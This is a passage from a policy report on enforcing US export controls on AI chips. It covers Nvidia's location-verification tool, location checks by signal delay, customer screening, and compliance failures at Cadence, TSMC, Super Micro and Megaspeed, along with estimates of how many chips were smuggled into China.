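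But the estimate could be far too low without making audits unaffordable. Suppose that each visit costs $30,000, and that auditors make 1,000 visits a month for every million chips, enough to give a 500-chip site a 95% chance of a visit within six months. The annual cost per chip is

1,000 × 12 × $30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $360,

or about 0.7% of the $50,000 price that Grunewald's figures imply. The importer of a few dozen chips would pay proportionally more if it needed even one visit a year, so BIS might have to exempt the smallest buyers or subsidise their audits. An exemption would give smugglers a reason to buy in small lots.

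Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would also need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the scheme. They would have to act on the reports promptly, which BIS has not always managed with its own checks. In Gujarat, the regulator considered the old audits so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality, and industry sued to abolish the requirement because nobody followed up on the reports.

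Trade secrets are a more serious concern for cloud providers than for chip importers. A provider's logs show which companies are renting large amounts of compute and when, which could reveal a competitor's plans. Auditors can partly address this concern by examining confidential records and disclosing only their conclusions. They can also measure compute without seeing a customer's code or data, and Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to heavy users in high-risk countries. Their proposal for catching customers that split work among several providers is harder to defend on trade-secret grounds, because competing providers would share information about their customers.

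Confidentiality also limits what an audit can prove to outsiders. A foreign government that sees only a favourable conclusion has to trust the auditor instead of the company. It would at least need to know who hired the auditor, which sites and customers the audit covered, and what it left out.

Even an honest auditor can be wrong. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Smugglers may also deceive inspectors, as prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case did with dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald admit that most of their checks rely partly on material from the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify it. They recommend that inspectors confirm that the machines work,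 look for signs of tampering on labels and verify the identity of the staff they meet. A more demanding check would require a running chip to prove its identity cryptographically. A determined smuggler could defeat any one of these precautions, but each makes deception harder.

These precautions are less useful when the chips are genuine and in the right place but the provider is hiding who uses them. The provider could record a Chinese company's work under the name of a Malaysian one. Hiding the work altogether would be harder, because an auditor could compare the logs with the hours billed and the electricity used. An auditor who suspected a false name would have to find out who was really paying the bills.

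## What firms can see of where chips are and who uses them

All three views of delegated enforcement depend on how much the firms can find out. The firms can know a good deal about where a chip is, less about who the customer is, and least about what the customer is doing.

### Where the chip is

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had presented the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping chips running well. By early November 2026, providers in South-East Asia reportedly had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The wider requirement has no start date yet, according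 to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It does not cover the largest cloud companies or buyers that run chips only for themselves.

To use the tool, an operator installs a small program on each server. The program sends Nvidia the chips' serial numbers, the server's public internet address, and readings such as temperature and power use. On newer chips, it also collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a built-in cryptographic key. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the company's servers then compare the signed measurements with expected values and return a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the operator requests it.

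A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is, because a smuggled chip can also pass. The signed check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Operators can enrol older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, in Fleet Intelligence, but it cannot confirm their identity cryptographically.

Nvidia has said less about how the tool establishes location. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the program collects, and the only location data it includes is the public internet address. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries, but the operator assigns each machine to its zone. The zones alone therefore show only where the operator says the machines are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers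 to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delay. Both accounts could be right, since Nvidia's servers could time the replies without the program recording anything.

### Location by signal delay

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply *t* milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 200 × *t* km there and back, so

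maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Congestion, slow equipment and indirect cable routes can lengthen the trip, so a slow reply alone doesn't show that the chip is far away. It makes sense to send many messages and use the fastest reply.

Suppose a buyer declares that its chips are in Singapore, where Nvidia has a trusted server. If a chip's fastest reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the server. It could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor, or the Indonesian island of Batam, but not in China. Even a 10-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

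If the fastest reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore with a bad connection. Nvidia would have reason to ask questions but no proof of where the chip is. A second server in Hong Kong could provide that proof. If the chip replies to it within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Hong Kong and cannot be in Singapore.

Voltgrid News cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but not to tell apart two data centres in Singapore, which matters if a licence covers only one of them.

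Avellar and Grunewald give the method their highest rating for effectiveness and their lowest for intrusiveness. It would also be cheap. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. At $50,000 a chip, even the higher annual figure equals the price of 250 chips. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

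The rating is a little generous, since Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that a capable adversary could distort the timings or compromise the servers. They recommend a central register of where each chip should be, which does not yet exist, and a dense network of servers near high-risk countries.

The method also works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot find chips in a shipping container or a warehouse, where smugglers may divert them.

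### Chips that do not report

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. The company shipped at least 1.2 million AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, so this is about a week's shipments at that rate. The new requirement should raise the number, but the operator still runs the program, and Nvidia's instructions allow the operator to withdraw a machine, for example when retiring it.

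Nvidia can detect unenrolled chips by comparing enrolments with its sales records, at least for chips that it can trace to a particular buyer. Suppose that a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and enrolled 9,200. The other 800 might be in crates, awaiting repair or in another country, so Nvidia would have to ask. If the gap remains unexplained, Nvidia can no longer easily say that it had no reason to suspect anything. The tool therefore weakens the critics' argument that sellers benefit from ignorance, provided that Nvidia makes the comparison.

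Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that does not depend on the network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a buyer had diverted 500 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 60 would include at least one of the missing ones with a probability of

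1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Operators already remove chips for repair. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. A request for 60 chips out of 10,000 would take 0.6%, which would more than double a year's removals at that rate, though the number would still be small. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

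### Who sees the location data

The operator can see its own chips on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts and download an inventory as a spreadsheet. Nvidia receives the data behind the dashboard. BIS audits also use the records, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that officials see the records during audits, not continuously.

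The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the operator can change the period. An investigator looking into a three-year-old diversion might therefore find the invoice, which the exporter must keep for five years, but no record of where the chip was running.

The program can read a machine's data but not change its settings. If the data show a chip in the wrong country, Nvidia can report it, refuse to service it or stop selling to the buyer, but cannot use the program to switch the chip off.

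### Bills that would require location checks

A company can drop its own requirement when political attention moves on. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would direct the commerce secretary to require location checks for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, leaving votes in the full House and the Senate. The bill would require a mechanism that uses whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, rather than signal delay specifically, so a weak method could satisfy the law if nothing better were ready.

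The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with chip rental rather than location, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to chips. Nvidia says it supports writing the November 2026 remote access rule into law. The annual defence bill could also include new controls. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on 30 November that the bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

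### Who the customer is

A company from Beijing can use a chip every day without the chip leaving an approved data centre in Singapore. Fleet Intelligence would report the chip's location correctly, but the machine records identify only the hardware and not the company renting it.

To trace ownership, a seller starts with the buyer's registered name, number and address, its directors and executives, and its shareholders with the size of each stake. It then looks up the owners of those shareholders, and their owners, until it reaches people or a company that nobody else controls. It checks the names against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, and BIS's lists of military users, parties barred from exporting and parties BIS could not verify. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen search corporate filings automatically. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters now mostly collect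 documents and general company information, which some exporters compare with local business registers. The two would reserve the deeper search for high-risk sales.

A seller looking for the ultimate parent has to follow control up the chain of owners, because just multiplying their shares can hide who has it. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a data centre operator in Malaysia. The Shanghai company's economic share of the operator is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which looks like a minority stake. But it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, so it controls the operator.

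The search also depends on what companies have to disclose. If one company in the chain is registered somewhere that keeps owners' names private, the seller has to take the buyer's word or give up the sale. An automated platform has the same problem, since it can only search the records it holds. A new shell company may have no recorded connection to China, so its results would look the same as an honest start-up's.

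Even an accurate customer check describes the buyer only on the day of the sale. A month later, the owners may sell the company, or the company may sell the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend customer checks for screening buyers before export, not for monitoring them afterwards. They rate even enhanced checks as only moderately effective.

Resellers are a separate problem because each seller knows only its own buyer. If the last seller in a chain is careless, the earlier sellers' checks may achieve little. Nvidia's size and expertise don't help much when that last seller is a small reseller it may never have dealt with. This is the critics' best evidence that firms lack the information they need, although officials reading the same invoices would do no better.

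A cloud provider deals with its customers continuously, so it can notice when a different company starts paying the bills or a three-person firm rents a thousand chips. But it still has to use the same incomplete registers to find out who owns a customer. If the customer rents the chips out to someone else, the provider may not know the final user's name, even though the November rule covers indirect access.

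More screening also burdens honest buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, complaining that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. A location report might reassure BIS that such customers still have their chips, though they would have to prove their identity separately.

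### What the customer uses the compute for

Some rules depend on what a customer does with its compute. BIS has said that Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country. An American cloud provider may therefore need to know whether a customer is training a model and for what purpose.

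Training, which creates or improves a model, tends to use hardware differently from inference, which runs a finished one. A large training run keeps many chips busy for days or weeks, constantly exchanging results. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with the number of people using the model. Its speed often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate.

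A provider can look for these patterns without reading the customer's code. Its billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Hardware readings show how busy the chips' calculating units were, how much data moved to and from memory and between chips, and how much power the chips drew. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged it probably feasible for providers to recognise large training runs from such data, but they listed making this classification robust to evasion as an unsolved problem.

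Nvidia's program collects the same kinds of readings to monitor performance and find faults, so the company could probably learn something about how customers use enrolled chips long after it has sold them.

The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than it was in 2024. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, even though it is part of a training run. A provider that sees only hardware readings could easily misclassify the work.

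How often a classifier is wrong determines what a provider can safely do with it. Take a provider with 10,000 large jobs in a quarter, of which 50 are training runs that it needs to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its classifier detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs. It would flag about 48 real training runs and

9,950 × 0.02 = 199

other jobs, so about four flags in five would be wrong. The provider could reasonably ask those 247 customers for an explanation, but it would do a lot of damage if it cut them all off.

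### Counting compute

Providers can measure the amount of compute more reliably than its purpose, using the formula that Avellar and Grunewald propose for audits. If a customer rents 300 Blackwell chips for 30 days (about 2.59 million seconds) and achieves 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the total is

300 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations.

The provider knows exactly how many chips were used and for how long, but it may have to estimate what share of their peak speed they reached and which number format they used. At 20% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the total would be 3.9 × 10²³ operations. At 50% with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, it would be 1.9 × 10²⁴, five times as much. Hardware readings would narrow this range considerably.

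The uncertainty would matter under a rule about total compute. It doesn't affect the threshold in the November 2026 rule, because an operator can apply that threshold by counting chips, whether they are in use or idle. Identifying the companies that use the chips is much harder.

### What needs the customer's code and data

A provider cannot see the training data unless the customer shares it, and it cannot tell from hardware readings whether the customer ran a particular safety test on its model. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, a set of techniques for protecting data while a chip processes it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

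The purpose of a model is at least as hard to establish. Training a model to estimate harvests from satellite images could produce much the same readings as training one to find warships. A provider can compare a customer's declared purpose with its business records, and might question a small biology laboratory that suddenly used an enormous amount of compute. Avellar and Grunewald give this check their lowest rating for effectiveness, because a front company can have a plausible line of business. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers could miss them.

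The critics are largely right that firms depend on what customers choose to tell them when a rule covers what chips are used for. An independent auditor would have the same difficulty unless it could inspect the code. But for limits on the number or location of chips, firms can collect evidence without relying on the customer's word, and an auditor can test that evidence.

No single firm holds all of that evidence. Nvidia can connect a serial number to its first buyer, and a cloud provider can connect the same number to a renter. Someone has to combine the two records to discover that chips sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur now serve one in Shenzhen. The November rule gives sellers a reason to ask operators about their renters, but operators may offer only an assurance and not their logs.

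| What a firm might need to know | Chip designer | Server builder | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is before installation | Its own shipping records, as far as the first buyer | Its own shipping records, as far as the first buyer | Delivery records for chips it has ordered |
| Where a running chip is | An estimate, if the operator uses a location tool | Little, unless it visits or repairs the machine | The exact location, in its own data centre |
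| Who bought the chip | Its direct buyer, and sometimes later ones | Its direct buyer, and sometimes later ones | Itself, or the company whose chips it operates |
| Who rents the chip | What the operator discloses | What the operator discloses | Its direct customer, but not always the owner or final user |
| How much compute the renter used | A rough estimate for enrolled machines | Nothing, in most cases | Chips and hours exactly, operations approximately |
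| Whether the work is training or inference | Perhaps, for enrolled machines | Nothing, in most cases | Probably, for large jobs |
| What the model is for | What the buyer declares | What the buyer declares | What the customer declares or chooses to share |

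## What firms did when compliance cost them sales

A firm that learns something worrying about a customer must still be willing to lose the sale. Most of the public evidence on whether firms are willing comes from cases that went wrong. The four most relevant cases involve a seller of chip-design software, a foundry, a server builder and a chip designer, and range from an admitted crime to an open investigation.

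### A customer with two names

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In February 2015 the US government put one of its Chinese customers, the National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers were helping to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence then needed a licence to supply the university, but it kept selling to it without one under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center.

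Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to break the export rules, so the main facts are not in dispute. Its employees in China knew who the customer was and had installed equipment on the university's campus. A few months after the listing, their head of sales told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff.

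The sales to the alias totaled about $45 million, and the conspiracy lasted from 2015 to 2021. Officials, not Cadence's compliance staff, appear to have uncovered it. BIS demanded the company's records in February 2021, six years after the listing, and Cadence pleaded guilty more than four years later. It paid a little over $140 million in fines and forfeiture, about three times the value of the sales. If its margin was 90%, which is plausible for software, it earned about $41 million from them. In the earlier incentive model, a penalty of that size deters a knowing violation only if the chance of punishment is above 41 ÷ 141, or about 0.29.

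US law generally holds a company responsible for what its employees know and do in the course of their work, so Cadence could not use its compliance department's ignorance as a defense. The case is the clearest proven example of what critics of delegation fear, because the sales staff protected a customer from the company's own screening. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, because they are physical goods that someone can later find in the wrong place.

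### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

The TSMC case involved far more hardware, and it is much less certain what the company knew. Since September 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, TechInsights found a chip inside a Huawei AI processor. It matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo that month.

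All three companies deny wrongdoing. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and it may not have done so knowingly.

Lennart Heim, who proposed the four roles for cloud providers, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, which had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more. Because the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales, a penalty that large would require sales of at least $500 million.

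Whether TSMC should have noticed the connection to Huawei is debatable. Sophgo sold few AI products of its own, so its orders for millions of large AI chips were surprising. TSMC had also made an earlier version of the same Huawei processor before 2020, so its engineers might have recognised the design. But Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, and a foundry relies mostly on the designer to say who the final user is. TechInsights found the connection by opening a finished Huawei processor, which TSMC could have paid a laboratory to do.

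The US government responded by leaving less to the foundry's judgement. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and began presuming that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is export-controlled.

### Super Micro's compliance holds

Prosecutors say that Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious of a buyer and that people inside the company helped the buyer get past them. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a South-East Asian company order servers in its own name,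 and that the company then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

The main warning sign was that the buyer had nowhere to put so many servers, one of BIS's red flags for data centres. As the buyer's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Liaw and Chang then took steps to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would seem to have enough data centre space.

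When Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers. They prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

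Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. No court has decided what either man did. Super Micro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive says the three men deceived the company. Super Micro has cut ties with them, and its independent directors are investigating the sales and the compliance programme.

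If the allegations are true, the company's compliance team was prepared to lose a customer worth billions of dollars, but senior colleagues could get a hold lifted. That would make the company an ineffective gatekeeper rather than a willing smuggler. A compliance department can do little to stop a shipment if the executives who want the sale can restart it.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Much less is settled about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that started in 2023. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Senator Cotton's office (2025) told the commerce secretary in October 2025 that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, which it described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

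Megaspeed was an obvious company to investigate because it was new, had Chinese origins and had billions of dollars to spend. Those facts did not prove wrongdoing, because until November 2026 a data centre in a third country could legally rent chips to Chinese customers. But Nvidia needed to know whether Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent, in which case the sales required licences, and whether the chips were staying where Megaspeed said they were.

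The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a US government statement in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Nvidia did this about four months before Cotton's letter, but only after officials had asked about the customer.

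Later accounts are hard to reconcile with that decision. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips arriving for Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. That same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. A server builder may have supplied the chips, since Megaspeed reportedly also bought from one called Aivres. If so, Nvidia's ban did not stop a partner from selling Nvidia chips to a customer Nvidia had rejected.

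It is also unclear where all the chips are. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Stanciuc describes the shortfall as an undercount in the figures Nvidia gave US officials for sales through its hardware partners, which would mean that Nvidia did not know how many chips its partners had sold, rather than that chips were missing. Nvidia said in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place. In December it said that the missing hardware was in other warehouses, which it had since checked, but it gave no number. It had also told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment.

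Jensen Huang told the Senate he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would keep investigating. He could believe this and Megaspeed could still be on the "no sell" list, because a company can drop a customer as a precaution. However, a person familiar with the call told Bloomberg that in about August 2026 Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, gave a White House official a different reason for the listing, which was the bad publicity around Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Jensen Huang has admitted an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang (no relation). When a seller's chief executive has a personal tie to a customer, someone outside the company should screen that customer.

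Neither Singapore nor the United States has finished investigating Megaspeed. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning, and their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues. Megaspeed says it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads the US investigation, and its joint statement with Commerce concerns possible crimes by Megaspeed, not by Nvidia. *DOJ urged to investigate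 Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that fifteen national security and AI policy specialists have asked the department to examine whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself".

Huang also told the Senate that no company alone can stop smuggling. Singapore's experience supports him. Its police had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, but learned of the American interest only when BIS inspected the company on 24 June. They needed records from other countries to find out where servers had gone after Malaysia. By the ministry's account, Super Micro gave them "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to US authorities for help with the company have produced little. Still, a chipmaker can find out how many of its chips its partners have sold to one customer without another government's help.

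### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia has also given up some business that US law allowed. On 3 November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to companies from outside China. The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the story (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The company had set no such limit before. It applied the limit only to new contracts and had its sales staff tell partners about it verbally.

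*Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the condition as a share of revenue instead of services, which would be stricter for an operator that charges Chinese customers more than others. It quotes a prediction that the condition "will definitely hurt business". Demand is strong, and *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million. That price also gives an operator with fewer Chinese renters a reason to sell its chips instead of renting them out.

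The limit is loose compared with the November 2026 rule, which took effect 16 days after the report. An operator with 10,000 Blackwell chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, whereas the rule requires a licence above 300. An operator can also meet a percentage by growing. If it rents 4,000 chips to Chinese companies and 2,000 to others, it needs at least

4,000 × 0.51 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 4,164

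chips for the others. It could buy 2,164 more chips, from Nvidia, and keep every Chinese customer it has.

Nvidia acted before the government required it to, and before Megaspeed became a scandal with its chief executive's resignation on 12 November. But Nvidia was already under public pressure. Cotton's letter was more than a year old, and Washington had been trying for years to close the rental route. A verbal instruction is hard for others to rely on, because an auditor would have no text to check contracts against and Nvidia could drop the condition as quietly as it introduced it.

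### New compliance posts

The other changes at Nvidia came after the scandal began. The board announced its committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, the day the 15 specialists sent their letter. On 30 November the company announced a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers, according to Martin, along with the wider requirement to use Fleet Intelligence. By the Senate hearing three days later, it had also created the two senior posts that Huang described there. Huang told senators he was having the chief security officer report directly to him.

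These compliance roles cost little compared with a lost customer, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia will refuse more sales. They could still matter, because a chief compliance officer who can block an order, and whom only the board can overrule, would close the gap that prosecutors describe at Super Micro. Huang did not mention any such power in his written testimony.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

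Microsoft's 2025 dispute with an Israeli military customer is a well-documented case of a large cloud provider cutting off a powerful customer because of how it used the service, though it did not involve export controls. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

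Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September, about seven weeks after the report, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. These records included the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands.

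Microsoft already had most of those records. Employees had been protesting about its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and in May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that its terms had been breached. Journalists then told it which customer and data centres to look at. Microsoft had not found the problem from its ordinary billing and usage data, but the data were useful once it had a specific allegation to test.

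The Microsoft case shows that a provider can switch off particular services without closing the whole account, and that it may do so even when the customer is the military of a close American ally. It is not delegated enforcement, because no government had asked Microsoft to enforce the limit. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article, which suggests that a refusal can end a provider's own involvement without ending the activity.

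### How many chips got through

None of these cases shows how many chips reached China illegally in total. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only chips smuggled into China, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

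To estimate how many chips were smuggled into China, Epoch AI first added up public allegations from indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Allegations about Super Micro's buyer account for about 141,000 of these, and allegations about Megaspeed for about 111,000. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

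A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Assume that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips reached China, along with half of the Megaspeed chips and all 30,000 of the rest. Multiply by 0.8 for the accuracy of the allegations, and divide by 0.25, Epoch AI's median guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000.

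Epoch AI's own simulation, which treats each number as uncertain, gave a median of about 530,000 for this method. The simplified figure would fall to about 434,000 if every missing Megaspeed chip turned out to be in Malaysia, and rise to about 790,000 if they had all gone to China. The detection rate has an even larger effect. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The simplified figure is about 1.5 million at 10% and about 191,000 at 80%.

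The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, although both used some of the same press reports.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. As one source, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though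 CNAS (2025) warns that these data are probably unreliable. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100 equivalents. That estimate built on the CNAS figures, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries record re-exports, and the figures cover only one smuggling route.

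According to Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought more compute into China by the end of 2025 than there is in the nearly 580,000 H200s that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by November 2026. Enforcement failures may therefore have weakened the American commitment about as much as the later decision to relax it.

### What the public cases leave out

| Case | Firm's duty | Warning signs | Who found the problem | How long it took | What followed |
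|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Obtain a licence to supply a listed university | Staff knew the customer was using an alias | Apparently US officials | Six years until BIS demanded records | Guilty plea and over $140 million in penalties |
| TSMC | Make no chips for Huawei without a licence | Large AI chip orders from a minor designer | An outside laboratory | Nearly three million chips, by one estimate | TSMC cut off Sophgo; all three companies deny wrongdoing |
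| Super Micro | Resolve red flags about the buyer | The buyer lacked space for the servers | Compliance staff had suspicions; prosecutors brought charges | About two years from first sales to charges | One guilty plea and one denial; company not charged |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Check for a Chinese parent and resolve red flags | New company, Chinese origins, billions in orders | Commerce Department | About a month from the records request to the "no sell" list | Investigations continue; imports after the ban remain unexplained |
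| Nvidia's 51% condition | None in US law at the time | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Officials and journalists | Years after the practice became known | Reported but not confirmed |
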